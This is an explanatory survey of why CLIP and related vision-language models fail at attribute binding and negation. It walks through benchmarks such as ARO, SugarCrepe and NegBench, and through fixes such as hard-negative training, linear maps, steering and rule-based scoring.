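Caption writers often leave out counts, positions and absent things, but they can't leave out word order. The caption "a black dog and a white cat" states which animal is black, yet CLIP often fails to score it higher than "a white dog and a black cat" for a matching image. CLIP has trouble with binding, which means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour because the model matches an image to the set of words in a caption and ignores how they combine. Since the captions contain the information in this case, the training method must be at least part of the explanation.

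### The ARO benchmark

CLIP's reputation as a bag-of-words model comes largely from ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. Two of its tests use photos from Visual Genome, a dataset in which annotators labelled objects, their attributes and their relations. The researchers found pairs of objects that each spanned at least a quarter of the photo's width and height, cropped the photo to the smallest box around both, and filled in a template to make a correct and an incorrect caption.

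The attribution test has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation test has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The researchers removed symmetric relations like "next to", for which both captions would be true. In two further tests, the model has to pick the original caption of a COCO or Flickr30k photo over four scrambled versions of it. (Flickr30k is another set of photos with several captions each.)

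The table shows the scores in percent for CLIP and three other image-text models of the time.

| | Attribution | Relation | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP | 62 | 59 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 88 | 59 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 87 | 73 | 36 | 47 |
| FLAVA | 73 | 24 | 4 | 13 |

CLIP performs close to chance on attributes and relations. BLIP does much better on attributes, possibly because one of its components processes image and text together instead of encoding them separately and comparing the vectors. But BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

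CLIP's scores on the order tests are more than twice what guessing would give, so it has some sensitivity to word order. The relation scores are rough because they are averages that count each of the 48 relations equally, and some relations have only about ten cases. Nearly two thirds of the cases involve "to the left of" or "to the right of", on which every model scored within two points of 50%.

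CLIP does much better when the wrong option involves a different word. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) gave it a sentence and two photos, one of which had the wrong subject, verb or object. CLIP scored the right photo higher 87% of the time when the subject was wrong, 89% when the object was wrong and 81% when the verb was wrong. It mostly recognises what the words refer to, but has trouble when two captions contain the same words.

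### Why matching words is enough

Earlier tests did not reveal the problem because they measured retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image among thousands, or the right image for a caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated such a test on 5,000 COCO images after shuffling all the words in every caption. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images with the original captions and for 34.1% with the shuffled ones. BLIP fell from 81.4% to 69.0%.

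The researchers call these losses marginal, which fits BLIP better than CLIP, whose score fell by about a third. But with 5,000 images and about five captions for each, a random guess would be right once in 5,000 tries. The models therefore keep most of their ability to find the right caption when word order is removed. Some of the loss may also come from scrambled text being unusual rather than from the missing order.

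CLIP's training task is a retrieval test of the same kind, with 32,768 captions per batch. An invented example shows how well a model can do on this task by adding up word matches. A photo has the caption "orange cat on blue sofa", and the model adds 0.1 to a caption's similarity score for each noun or adjective that fits something in the photo, so the true caption scores 0.4. With a temperature of 0.02, the true caption has a weight of 1 and each wrong caption has a weight of exp((its score − 0.4)/0.02).

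| Words that fit the photo | Wrong captions in the batch | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.0067 | 0.0472 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.000045 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 0.0000003 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.0001 |

The wrong captions have a total weight of 0.0508, so the true caption gets a probability of 1/1.0508 = 0.952, and the loss is 0.050. Random guessing would give a loss of log 32,768, or 10.40, so counting words almost solves the task.

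The caption "blue cat on orange sofa" would also score 0.4. If it were in the batch, it would add 1 to the total weight, the probability of the true caption would drop to 1/2.0508 = 0.488, and the loss would rise to 0.718. A model that could bind colours to objects would avoid this rise, but only in batches that contain the swapped caption. If one batch in a thousand does, binding lowers the average loss per photo by about 0.0007, while word matching has already lowered it by 10.35. Similarly, when the model matches captions to images, binding would help only if the batch contained a photo of a blue cat on an orange sofa.

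Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that ignoring word order is a shortcut that training rewards. They could not afford to train a CLIP model from scratch to test this directly, but their next experiment provides some support.

### Training on swapped captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued training a small CLIP model on COCO with two kinds of hard negatives and called the result NegCLIP. For each caption, a program makes a wrong version by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. For each image, the researchers also add one of its three most similar images to the batch, along with that image's captions. The half of the loss that matches images to texts becomes

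L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s⁻ᵢⱼ/τ) ) ]

where s⁻ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and the swapped version of caption j. The half that matches texts to images has no such term because no image belongs to a swapped caption.

The researchers also trained a second model on COCO without hard negatives. The table gives the results in percent.

| | CLIP | COCO training without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
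|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Relation | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| COCO order | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Flickr30k order | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Right COCO caption ranked first | 50 | 59 | 56 |

The middle column is good evidence for the batch argument. Five passes through COCO's careful captions made CLIP better at finding the right caption but worse at recognising its word order. The captions contained plenty of information about order, but the ordinary loss did little to train the model to use it.

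NegCLIP's scores suggest that it partly learned which sentences sound normal. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 58% to 97% on "sitting on", but it stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of" and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". A model can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the photo, whereas both orders of "left of" are usually plausible.

### Wrong captions that read oddly

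Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested how well models could pick the correct caption without seeing the image. One language model rated the captions for plausibility and another rated them for grammar, and each picked the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, such text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The wrong captions included "A gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" and strings that were not sentences.

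They then built a benchmark without this weakness, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions for COCO images, and people removed any that were true of the image. The researchers next calculated the difference between each text-only model's ratings of the right and wrong captions. For each size of difference, they kept as many examples in which the ratings favoured the wrong caption as examples in which they favoured the right one. The text-only models therefore score about 50% on the final 7,512 examples.

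NegCLIP's advantage was smaller on SugarCrepe. On swapped captions made by the old rules, NegCLIP scored 94.4%, compared with 68.8% for CLIP trained on COCO without hard negatives. On SugarCrepe's 912 swapped captions, the two models scored 75.3% and 70.8%, while people scored 99.5%. The original CLIP model scored 63.3% on the SugarCrepe captions, so more than half of NegCLIP's improvement came from training on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images.

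Swaps were difficult for all 17 CLIP models. The best one identified 96.9% of the captions with a wrong object, but no model scored above 74.9% when two attributes were swapped. Model size made little difference among the seven OpenAI models, which were all trained on the same data. The smallest scored 68.5% on swapped attributes, and the largest, with six times as many parameters, scored 66.7%.

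Winoground, an older benchmark from 2022, avoids the problem of odd captions in another way. Each of its 400 hand-made examples has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a text-only model can't do better than chance. The models of the time also scored around chance. But as Hsieh and colleagues note, later work found that many of the examples also require common sense or contain details that are hard to see, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model failed at binding.

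### Harmless rewording

A model that binds attributes correctly should also detect when a change to a caption preserves its meaning. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added a third caption to each case in ARO's attribution test. This caption, which they call a hard positive, changes the word order but keeps the meaning. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". To pass, a model must score both true captions above the false one.

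Under this rule, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 49.6%, and NegCLIP's from 70.9% to 56.7%. The drops are less serious than they look because the chance level also falls, from 50% to 33.3%. NegCLIP's lead over CLIP shrinks from about 10 points to 7. A better sign of trouble is that CLIP ranks one true caption above the false one and the other below it in 21.7% of cases, and NegCLIP does so in 26.4%.

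Kamath and colleagues attribute this to NegCLIP's training data, in which every altered caption is wrong. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to detect alterations, without learning which ones change the meaning.

The clearest evidence comes from another model, DAC-LLM, trained on machine-written captions and on wrong captions with a replaced word. It scored the original caption higher than a false one in 87.6% of cases, but passed the stricter test in only 48.9%. Its average similarity was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for harmless rewordings. For an image of brown grass, it can score "chestnut grass" lower than "blue grass".

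Kamath and colleagues trained models on 591,753 captions altered to change their meaning (hard negatives) and the same number altered without changing it, all made from COCO's captions. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy on the strict test from 60.5% to only 61.1% with swaps, and from 55.7% to 58.0% with replaced words. People scored 100% and 97%, respectively. Training on one kind of harmless change also did not make models robust to the other, so they probably learned particular patterns of rewording rather than what captions mean in general.

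### What each encoder knows

All these tests compare an image vector with a text vector, so a wrong answer could have several causes. The image vector may not encode which object is red, the text vector may not encode which noun "red" belongs to, or both may encode this information in forms that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) set out to distinguish these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

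The researchers needed images in which they knew every object and colour, so they used three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals with unusual colours or textures, but the animal on the left is always blue or grassy and the one on the right is always red or stony, so a model could use position as a clue. The researchers made the third set, PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals and eight colours in random positions.

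In a repeat of the usual test, CLIP had to choose between a caption like "red cube and blue sphere" and its swapped version. It was right in 56% of cases on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately, with each probe predicting the colour or texture of one kind of object, such as the cube, whatever else was in the scene. They tested the probes on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in the probes' training data. The probes were right in 96%, 99% and 95% of cases for images from the three datasets, and in at least 99% for text, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing. The outputs of both encoders therefore contained the information that CLIP failed to use when it compared those outputs.

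A probe might succeed just because an embedding contains so many numbers. As a control, the researchers trained encoders from scratch to identify which colours are present but not which object has each colour. Probes on these encoders reached only 66% for images and 85% for text.

The control is imperfect. The two objects in these CLEVR scenes have the same colour one time in eight. From a true bag of words, a probe could identify the two colours but would have to guess between them when they differed, so its accuracy would be 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56%. The text control scored far above this, so it must have kept a good deal of binding information without being trained to. For images, the gap between 66% and CLIP's 96% is more convincing.

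Another test used conjunctive search, a task psychologists use to study human vision. The task is to tell whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. Redness and roundness are present either way, so only their combination gives the answer. Classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. But CLIP did no better than chance at choosing between a caption that included the red sphere and one that didn't.

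As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, probe accuracy for images fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy for text stayed above 80%. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, because in a scene with several cubes the probe had to name all their colours correctly. It is also unclear how well any of these results carry over to real photos, for which nobody has such complete labels.

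### One matrix between text and image

If both encoders keep the information in forms that don't match, a conversion from one form to the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues put a matrix A between CLIP's image vector f and its text vector g:

s = fᵀ A g

CLIP itself was left unchanged, and only the matrix A was trained, using the contrastive loss with swapped captions as hard negatives. A started as the identity matrix, so it initially had no effect. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on held-out CLEVR scenes, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on the two animal datasets.

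A linear map can only rearrange and rescale what the text vector already contains, so this result is strong evidence that CLIP already had the information. The probes also support this conclusion. Each probe finds a direction in the embedding that corresponds to, say, a red cube. On CLEVR, the linear map raised the cosine similarity between the image and text directions from 0.20 to 0.75. Binding is therefore present in both embeddings, but CLIP represents it differently in each.

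The results on real photos are more modest. Training the matrix on COCO raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%, about the same as NegCLIP, which changes all of CLIP's parameters. A version trained without hard negatives reached 69%, so much of the gain came from training on COCO, as it did with NegCLIP. However, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46%.

The version without hard negatives also tests the batch argument. On CLEVR it reached 95%, matching the version with them. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured shapes, so a random batch of 1,024 captions will contain the swapped version of a given caption more than 99% of the time. COCO's captions are far more varied, and accuracy on ARO's COCO order test fell from 48% to 32% without hard negatives but rose to 81% with them. The ordinary loss can apparently teach binding if the batch happens to contain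 the swapped captions.

The matrix rarely works on combinations of colour and shape that were absent from training. In the main experiments, every colour had appeared with every shape during training, although not in the same pairs of objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also tried an older version of the CLEVR test that leaves some combinations out of training, such as brown cubes. Accuracy on those combinations was 1.29%, compared with 0.25% for a fully retrained CLIP model. The matrix seems to match images and text one familiar object at a time, without a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

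### How a single vector can hold two objects

Three of the same researchers looked for the reason a year later. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(red cube, blue sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

Such sums accounted for about 90% of the variation in text embeddings and 75% to 84% in image embeddings. The researchers could also edit a scene's embedding by subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another. In CLEVR scenes, a probe then identified the new object correctly 98% of the time. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, has much the same structure, so an image encoder doesn't seem to need captions to develop it.

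Whether the sum preserves binding depends on how the model makes each object's vector. Suppose it adds a colour vector to a shape vector. With the invented vectors red = (1, 3), blue = (1, 1), cube = (1, 2) and sphere = (3, 1), a red cube and a blue sphere give (2, 5) + (4, 2) = (6, 7). A blue cube and a red sphere give (2, 3) + (4, 4), which is also (6, 7). The model can't distinguish the scenes, so it is a true bag of words. If it instead multiplies the two vectors element by element, the scenes have different vectors, because the first gives (1, 6) + (3, 1) = (4, 7) and the second gives (1, 2) + (3, 3) = (4, 5).

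The probes succeeded, so CLIP must do more than add vectors. Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule behind its object vectors, and a small neural network could not predict them from colour and shape. The image encoder and the text encoder each seem to have memorised a separate vector for each combination. That would explain why their vectors don't match and why a matrix trained on familiar combinations fails on new ones.

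The researchers then trained small models of the same general design from scratch on artificial scenes. Models trained on enough different combinations learned to bind colours and shapes that had not appeared together in training, and did so by multiplication. Models trained on too few combinations still recognised colours and shapes separately but could not bind new pairs. A model with one vector per image can therefore learn binding, at least for simple scenes.

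Captions still matter for binding because a model needs to see many attributes with many objects to learn a general rule, and people don't name attributes evenly. The experiment with Dutch speakers showed that they mention an object's colour about five times as often when it is unusual, so captions are a skewed sample of the combinations in the pictures. Nobody seems to have tested whether this skew affects binding in a model trained on web data.

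### Models that write text

Generative models can score a caption by how likely they are to write it for a given image. This makes them more sensitive to word order than CLIP, but they also favor sentences that are common in general, which is the problem SugarCrepe exposed in the benchmarks. In an example from *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025), CLIP matches a photo of a firewoman with "hose carries firewoman", while a captioning model gets the order right but chooses "fireman carries hose".

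Their correction is to subtract the score that the text would get without the image:

score = log P(text | image) − log P(text)

The models can't run without an image, so Chung and colleagues estimate the second term with a completely black one. In one test, CLIP shortlisted 20 captions for each COCO photo, and OFA, a captioning model, ranked them. OFA put a right caption first for 33.4% of photos before the correction and 57.3% after it. CLIP's own ranking did so for 56.9%, so the corrected model was only slightly better than CLIP on ordinary captions. A generative model's high score on word order is therefore good evidence of binding only if the wrong captions are as plausible as the right ones.

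Access to more than one vector per image doesn't guarantee success either. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same type of CLIP image encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues tested, yet they report that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on conjunctive search in earlier work. The encoder's output may have contained the necessary information without the model using it in its answer.

Researchers were still working on attribute binding in both contrastive and generative models in 2026. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) adds an image-dependent correction to CLIP's score, and reports better binding and less reliance on how likely a caption is regardless of the image. For generative models, *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the harder case in which an image contains many objects of the same kind and the model has to assign each one its own attributes.

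## Negation

Kamath and colleagues' counts showed that captions hardly ever contain negation. The few that do are an unusual sample, because people mostly use "no" when something expected is missing from the picture. Negation therefore differs from matching colours to animals, which CLIP often gets wrong even though captions state which is which.

### When people write "no"

In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched Flickr30K and COCO for words such as "no", "not", "never" and "without", and for verbs such as "lack" and "miss", to find out what people negate. These words appeared in 0.56% of Flickr30K's captions and 0.54% of COCO's. Linguists usually explain negation by a mismatch between what people expect and what is true. If the Queen of England appeared in public in jeans, it would be sensible to say "she isn't wearing a dress", but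 if she wore a dress, it would be strange to say "she isn't wearing jeans".

Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted by hand the 892 different Flickr30K captions that contain a negation. In 488 of them, the writer notes that something is missing, such as the cap of a woman at her graduation. In another 90, the writer says that an action is not happening, for example that no one is stopping to help a woman who has fallen. In 71, the negation is part of an idiom or a quotation, such as a tattoo that reads "no regrets". Clothing is the most common topic, with 282 captions (32%) about people without a shirt and 59 (7%) about people without shoes.

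The picture only partly determines whether someone will use a negation. In both datasets, about 86% of the images with at least one negated caption have only one among their five. In *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (Berger, Frermann and colleagues, 2023), classifiers with pretrained image encoders predicted from the image alone whether its captions contained negation, with 62% to 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

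Counts of negation vary with the word list and the captions. Berger and colleagues used a longer list and found negation in 0.46% of English captions, 0.24% of German and 0.02% of Chinese. Their English rate is no higher than that of the 2016 study, which used mostly the same captions, so the two lists must differ in more than length. The Chinese captions mostly describe other photos, which makes the languages hard to compare. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, used the same 1,014 photos for three languages and found 27 negated captions in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch, out of 5,070 in each language. They consider these rates roughly equal, though chance alone would seldom produce a gap as large as 27 to 11. Only one photo, of a man with two prosthetic legs, drew a negation in all three languages.

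### Why "no" becomes a cue for bare chests

A model can lower its loss on negated captions without learning what "no" means. In Flickr30K, it can treat "without a shirt" as a label for a bare chest, just as it treats "beard" as a label for a beard, and van Miltenburg and colleagues think the examples are common enough for a machine to learn the link. Almost a third of all negated captions are about shirtless people, so even the word "no" or "without" alone is a clue that the photo shows someone shirtless.

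A logical operator would have to do much more. It would turn any word X into "no X" and match every picture that lacks X. To learn this rule, a model would need denials of many different things, and the captions mostly provide shirts and shoes. (Web captions will have a different mix, but nobody seems to have sorted them in this way.)

Contrastive training also provides little reward for learning the rule. Suppose one picture in a hundred shows a giraffe, and a batch of 32,768 pairs contains the caption "a giraffe". A model that knows the word can narrow the search to about 328 images, which lowers the loss for matching this caption to its image from log 32,768 = 10.40 to log 328 = 5.79. If the caption is "no giraffe", a model that understands it perfectly still has 32,440 candidates, and the loss only falls to 10.39. People leave out "no giraffe" because it gives a reader almost no information,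 and including it would hardly help the model for the same reason. The reward is larger for "a kitchen with no fridge", but only if the batch contains other kitchens with fridges.

### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a test of how well models understand negation, with about 79,000 examples from photos, videos and chest X-rays. It has two main tasks. In the retrieval task, a model searches a collection for the image that fits a description that includes a negation, such as "a beach with no people". In the multiple-choice task, it picks the one true caption out of four.

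For each image, the researchers list some objects that are present and choose one that is absent but often appears alongside them, such as a fork in a photo of a person at a table. If a dataset has no object labels, a language model proposes the absent object and an object detector checks that it is absent. For the retrieval task, they add a statement that the object is missing to an existing caption. For multiple choice, they fill in one of three templates: "includes A", "does not include B" or "includes A but not B". A language model then rewords the results to sound natural.

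CLIP's accuracy depends heavily on whether the correct caption is affirmative or negative. On photos from VOC2007, an older dataset with 20 kinds of object, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the test and got nearly the same result. The table gives the scores from the repeated test in percent. Guessing would score 25.

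| Form of the true caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ("includes A") | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| Mixed ("includes A but not B") | 39.3 | 59.0 |
| Denial ("does not include B") | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| All questions | 39.3 | 38.7 |

The 3% has the same cause as the below-chance scores on Kamath and colleagues' negation test. One VOC2007 photo shows a motorbike and no person. The true caption is "There is no person in this image", and a false one says that the image does not feature a motorbike. A model that ignores negation will score the false caption higher because it mentions an object in the photo. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias.

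CLIP may not ignore negation completely. A model that matched only nouns could not choose between "a motorbike" and "no motorbike", so it should score below CLIP's 82% on the affirmative questions. However, some affirmative captions name two objects that are present, which gives such a model an extra clue.

Negation lowers retrieval accuracy less because most of the query is still an ordinary caption. When the researchers added a negated statement to COCO queries, the share for which CLIP ranked the right image in its top five fell from 54.8% to 48.0%.

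Alhamoud and colleagues compared three model sizes, from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and found that larger models did no better at multiple choice. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did not beat CLIP either. But a table in the paper's appendix puts the largest model about 8 points ahead of the smallest on COCO and 11 points ahead on VOC2007. The same table gives CLIP 16% on COCO, while the main text gives 39%. When Pokhrel and colleagues repeated the evaluation, their result supported the main text. They also found that the more recent SigLIP 2 scored only 25.1% on the COCO questions.

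### Chest X-rays

If CLIP fails at negation only because people rarely write it, a model trained on text with many negations should do better. Radiology reports are one example of such text, since doctors routinely record which diseases they did not find.

In NegBench's small medical test, a model first chooses between two conditions for a chest X-ray, and then between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with "does not show". Accuracy fell from the first task to the second by 15.8 points for BiomedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. These drops are worrying for hospital use, but they hardly test the reporting-bias account. BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million scientific image-text pairs, and CONCH was made for pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Neither kind of text has to list what is absent the way a radiology report does.

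In *Bi-MCQ*, Kim and Lee (2026) provide a better test with three models whose developers did use chest X-rays and radiology reports. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image for which a sentence is true above a random image for which it is false. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows their results on ChestXray14, a public set of X-rays. The last column gives the score a model would get for the negative sentence if it ignored "no", which is 1 minus its score for the positive sentence.

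| | "There is [disease]" | "There is no [disease]" | If the model ignored "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |

All three do worse than chance on the negative sentence. For MedKLIP and KAD, adding "no" barely changes the ranking, so they return X-rays with the disease. The word changes CARZero's ranking more but still does not reverse it.

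This is evidence that missing data isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker for MedKLIP than for the other two models, because its developers first broke the reports down into medical terms and the relations between them, so its text encoder may have been trained on few sentences like the ones in the test. Kim and Lee also don't count how many denials each model was trained on.

They blame the contrastive objective. Most patients in these datasets don't have a given disease, so "no evidence of disease" is true of most images in a batch and teaches the model little, as with "no giraffe". They train the models further on questions that set affirmative, negative and mixed statements about the same diseases directly against each other. This raised CARZero's score on the negative sentence from 0.429 to 0.836. Compared with contrastive training on labelled X-rays, it also narrowed the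 gap between positive and negative sentences by an average of 0.12. However, the method adds network layers as well as a new objective, and it hardly helped MedKLIP on PadChest, a set of X-rays from another source (0.480 to 0.490).

### Training on negated captions

To supply the missing data, Alhamoud and colleagues took about 10 million captioned web images from the CC12M dataset and had a language model write three captions containing negation for each. They also made multiple-choice sets of one true caption and three false ones. They then trained CLIP further on different combinations of this data and tested it on COCO. The retrieval columns give the percentage of queries that returned the right image in the top five results.

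| Further training | Ordinary retrieval | Negated retrieval | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CC12M's original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with denials | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Captions with denials and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Two thirds of the improvement in negated retrieval, from 48.0 to 54.5, came from more training on ordinary captions, so that part has little to do with negation. The multiple-choice scores are more informative. Training on ordinary captions lowered the score, while training on captions with denials raised it under the same contrastive loss, so the missing data do matter. Adding a loss that makes true and false captions compete raised the score by another 7 points but made retrieval somewhat worse. In the breakdown by Pokhrel and colleagues, even this model was right on only about a third of the COCO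 questions whose answer was a denial.

Training on synthetic captions can also lead a model to treat all negated captions alike. ConCLIP (also written CoN-CLIP) is a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on captions that use "no", "not" or "without" to deny something the image shows. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted its embeddings for sentences of the form "X" and "not X" and found that the negated ones all fell in one small region, whichever object they mentioned. Because every negated caption in the training data was false, the model could succeed by moving the embedding of any caption with a negation word away from those of all images.

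*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) shows the drawback of this by testing false and true denials separately. On CC-Neg, where the model must reject a false denial, ConCLIP scored 99.7%, compared with 65.7% for CLIP. On NegRefCOCOg, where the model must choose which of two images fits a true denial, ConCLIP scored 55.2%, slightly below CLIP's 57.7%. That gap is only 11 of 440 questions, but ConCLIP also scored below CLIP at the two other model sizes Xu tried. Xu's own model, trained on both kinds of denial, scored 99.6% on CC-Neg and 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg, where guessing would give 50%, so it still did not do far better than chance on true denials.

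### A signal for negation inside the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder represents negation fairly well. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traced which parts of the encoder handle it. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model write negated versions of 4,000 COCO captions. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the negated captions from the originals, using the encoder's internal state at the end of each caption. By the fourth layer, the probe was at least 99% accurate in all three CLIP models tested.

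A program that only looked for words such as "no" and "without" would probably do about as well, so the probe shows that the encoder represents the presence of a negation, but not that it represents what the negation applies to.

Sammani and colleagues' next experiment is more interesting, because they used the probe to change CLIP's behaviour. The probe's weights define a direction d, scaled to length 1, that points from plain captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, they shift the encoder's state h at every layer towards d:

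h ← (1 − α)h + α‖h‖d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and including it keeps the new state at a similar scale. The best value of α was 0.13, so the state stays mostly the same. This technique, called steering, leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged and needs no images to find the direction.

They tested steering with 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, on 25,000 COCO images. The top image was right for 44.9% of queries with plain CLIP, 54.3% with steering, 53.1% with Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP, which had needed millions of synthetic captions, and 30.7% with ConCLIP. When two other models were used to judge the images, the fine-tuned CLIP scored slightly higher than steering, so the two are about equal on the top image, but steering did better over the top five.

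The direction d is the same whatever the query negates, so it cannot by itself make CLIP avoid cashiers. It presumably strengthens a signal that later layers combine with the noun. This would fit the findings on binding, where CLIP's encoders contain information that the comparison between image and text does not use.

Sammani and colleagues also tried ten queries about unusual scenes, such as "a book not made of paper". Plain CLIP ranked a correct image first for six of them, the fine-tuned model for five and steering for eight. With only ten queries, steering's lead of two over plain CLIP is weak evidence that it works better.

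### Correct images that count as errors

NegBench's retrieval task, like most tests of this kind, accepts only one image as correct for each query. Sammani and colleagues object that many others may fit. COCO has several images of clean, empty kitchens, and a query for a kitchen with no person fits all of them, but a model gets credit only for the one whose caption the researchers altered. Negation makes this problem worse because descriptions of what is absent are true of so many images.

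As an alternative, they had a generative model, Qwen3-VL, judge whether each retrieved image fits the rest of the description and whether it contains the denied object. By this measure, CLIP's top image fit the description and lacked the denied object for 40.3% of NegBench's COCO queries, compared with 24% under the benchmark's own labels.

Comparing the two answers also separates negation from ordinary matching. CLIP's top image fitted the rest of the description for 47.2% of queries. It fitted and also lacked the denied object for 40.3%, which is 85% of the images that fitted. The corresponding figures are 62.0%, 53.1% and 86% for NegCLIP, which learned from captions with swapped words, and 49.9%, 43.8% and 88% for the CLIP model trained on synthetic denials. NegCLIP's large lead therefore comes almost entirely from better ordinary matching. Most errors on this task are failures to match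 the rest of the description, probably because most pictures lack the denied object anyway.

The judge models can also be wrong, and they all came from one family. But they are asked affirmative questions about visible things, which such models usually answer well.

### Taking the denial out of the caption

Other methods from 2026 leave CLIP as it is and handle the negation separately. Psychologists have found that people seem to do something similar: they first identify what a sentence denies and then reverse its meaning. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, cite this as the model for their add-on, CLIPGlasses. One part of it estimates an embedding for the denied object, and another decides how heavily to penalise images that match it:

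score = similarity to the caption − λ · similarity to the denied object

The weight λ depends on the caption and the image. When trained on the same data, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions and ConCLIP scored 25.7%. CLIPGlasses also kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary object recognition. But its NegBench score is lower than the 39% that Alhamoud and colleagues report for CLIP without any add-on.

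Pokhrel and colleagues remove the negation from the text before passing it to CLIP. A small program splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen", which CLIP matches as usual, and "toaster", which lowers the score of an image that seems to contain one. If the caption is only a negation, such as "no chair", the score is 2c − e, where e is the evidence for a chair and c is a reference value fitted on other images. With c = 0.25, an image with strong evidence for a chair (e = 0.30) scores 0.20, and one with weak evidence (e = 0.18) scores 0.32.

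With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, this raised accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 24.8% to 74.6%. Accuracy reached 82.4% when the method could also compare the objects named in the four options, and 93.0% on VOC2007. CLIP's image encoder thus captures enough to tell whether most of these objects are absent. However, the logic of "no" comes from the formula, not from anything CLIP has learned. The method also works only for the absence of objects, so it cannot check, for example, that a skier is not looking at the camera.

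These results are relevant to a stronger claim that Sammani and colleagues repeat, that a single vector per image or text is too limited to handle negation reliably. The formula avoids that limit by comparing the image with more than one text.

### Models that write text

As with "before" and "after", generative models probably benefit from language models trained on ordinary text, which contains many negations. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, even though it uses a CLIP image encoder. This again suggests that the problem is mainly on the text side, although receiving all four options at once may also have helped LLaVA.

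Whether a preference for affirmative sentences helps a model depends on the test. It doesn't help on Kamath and colleagues' negation test, because all four options are negative statements. LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o scored near chance on that test. OpenAI's o1 did much better, perhaps because it can use written reasoning to do what Pokhrel and colleagues' formula does, such as checking whether a bear is furry and then reversing the answer.

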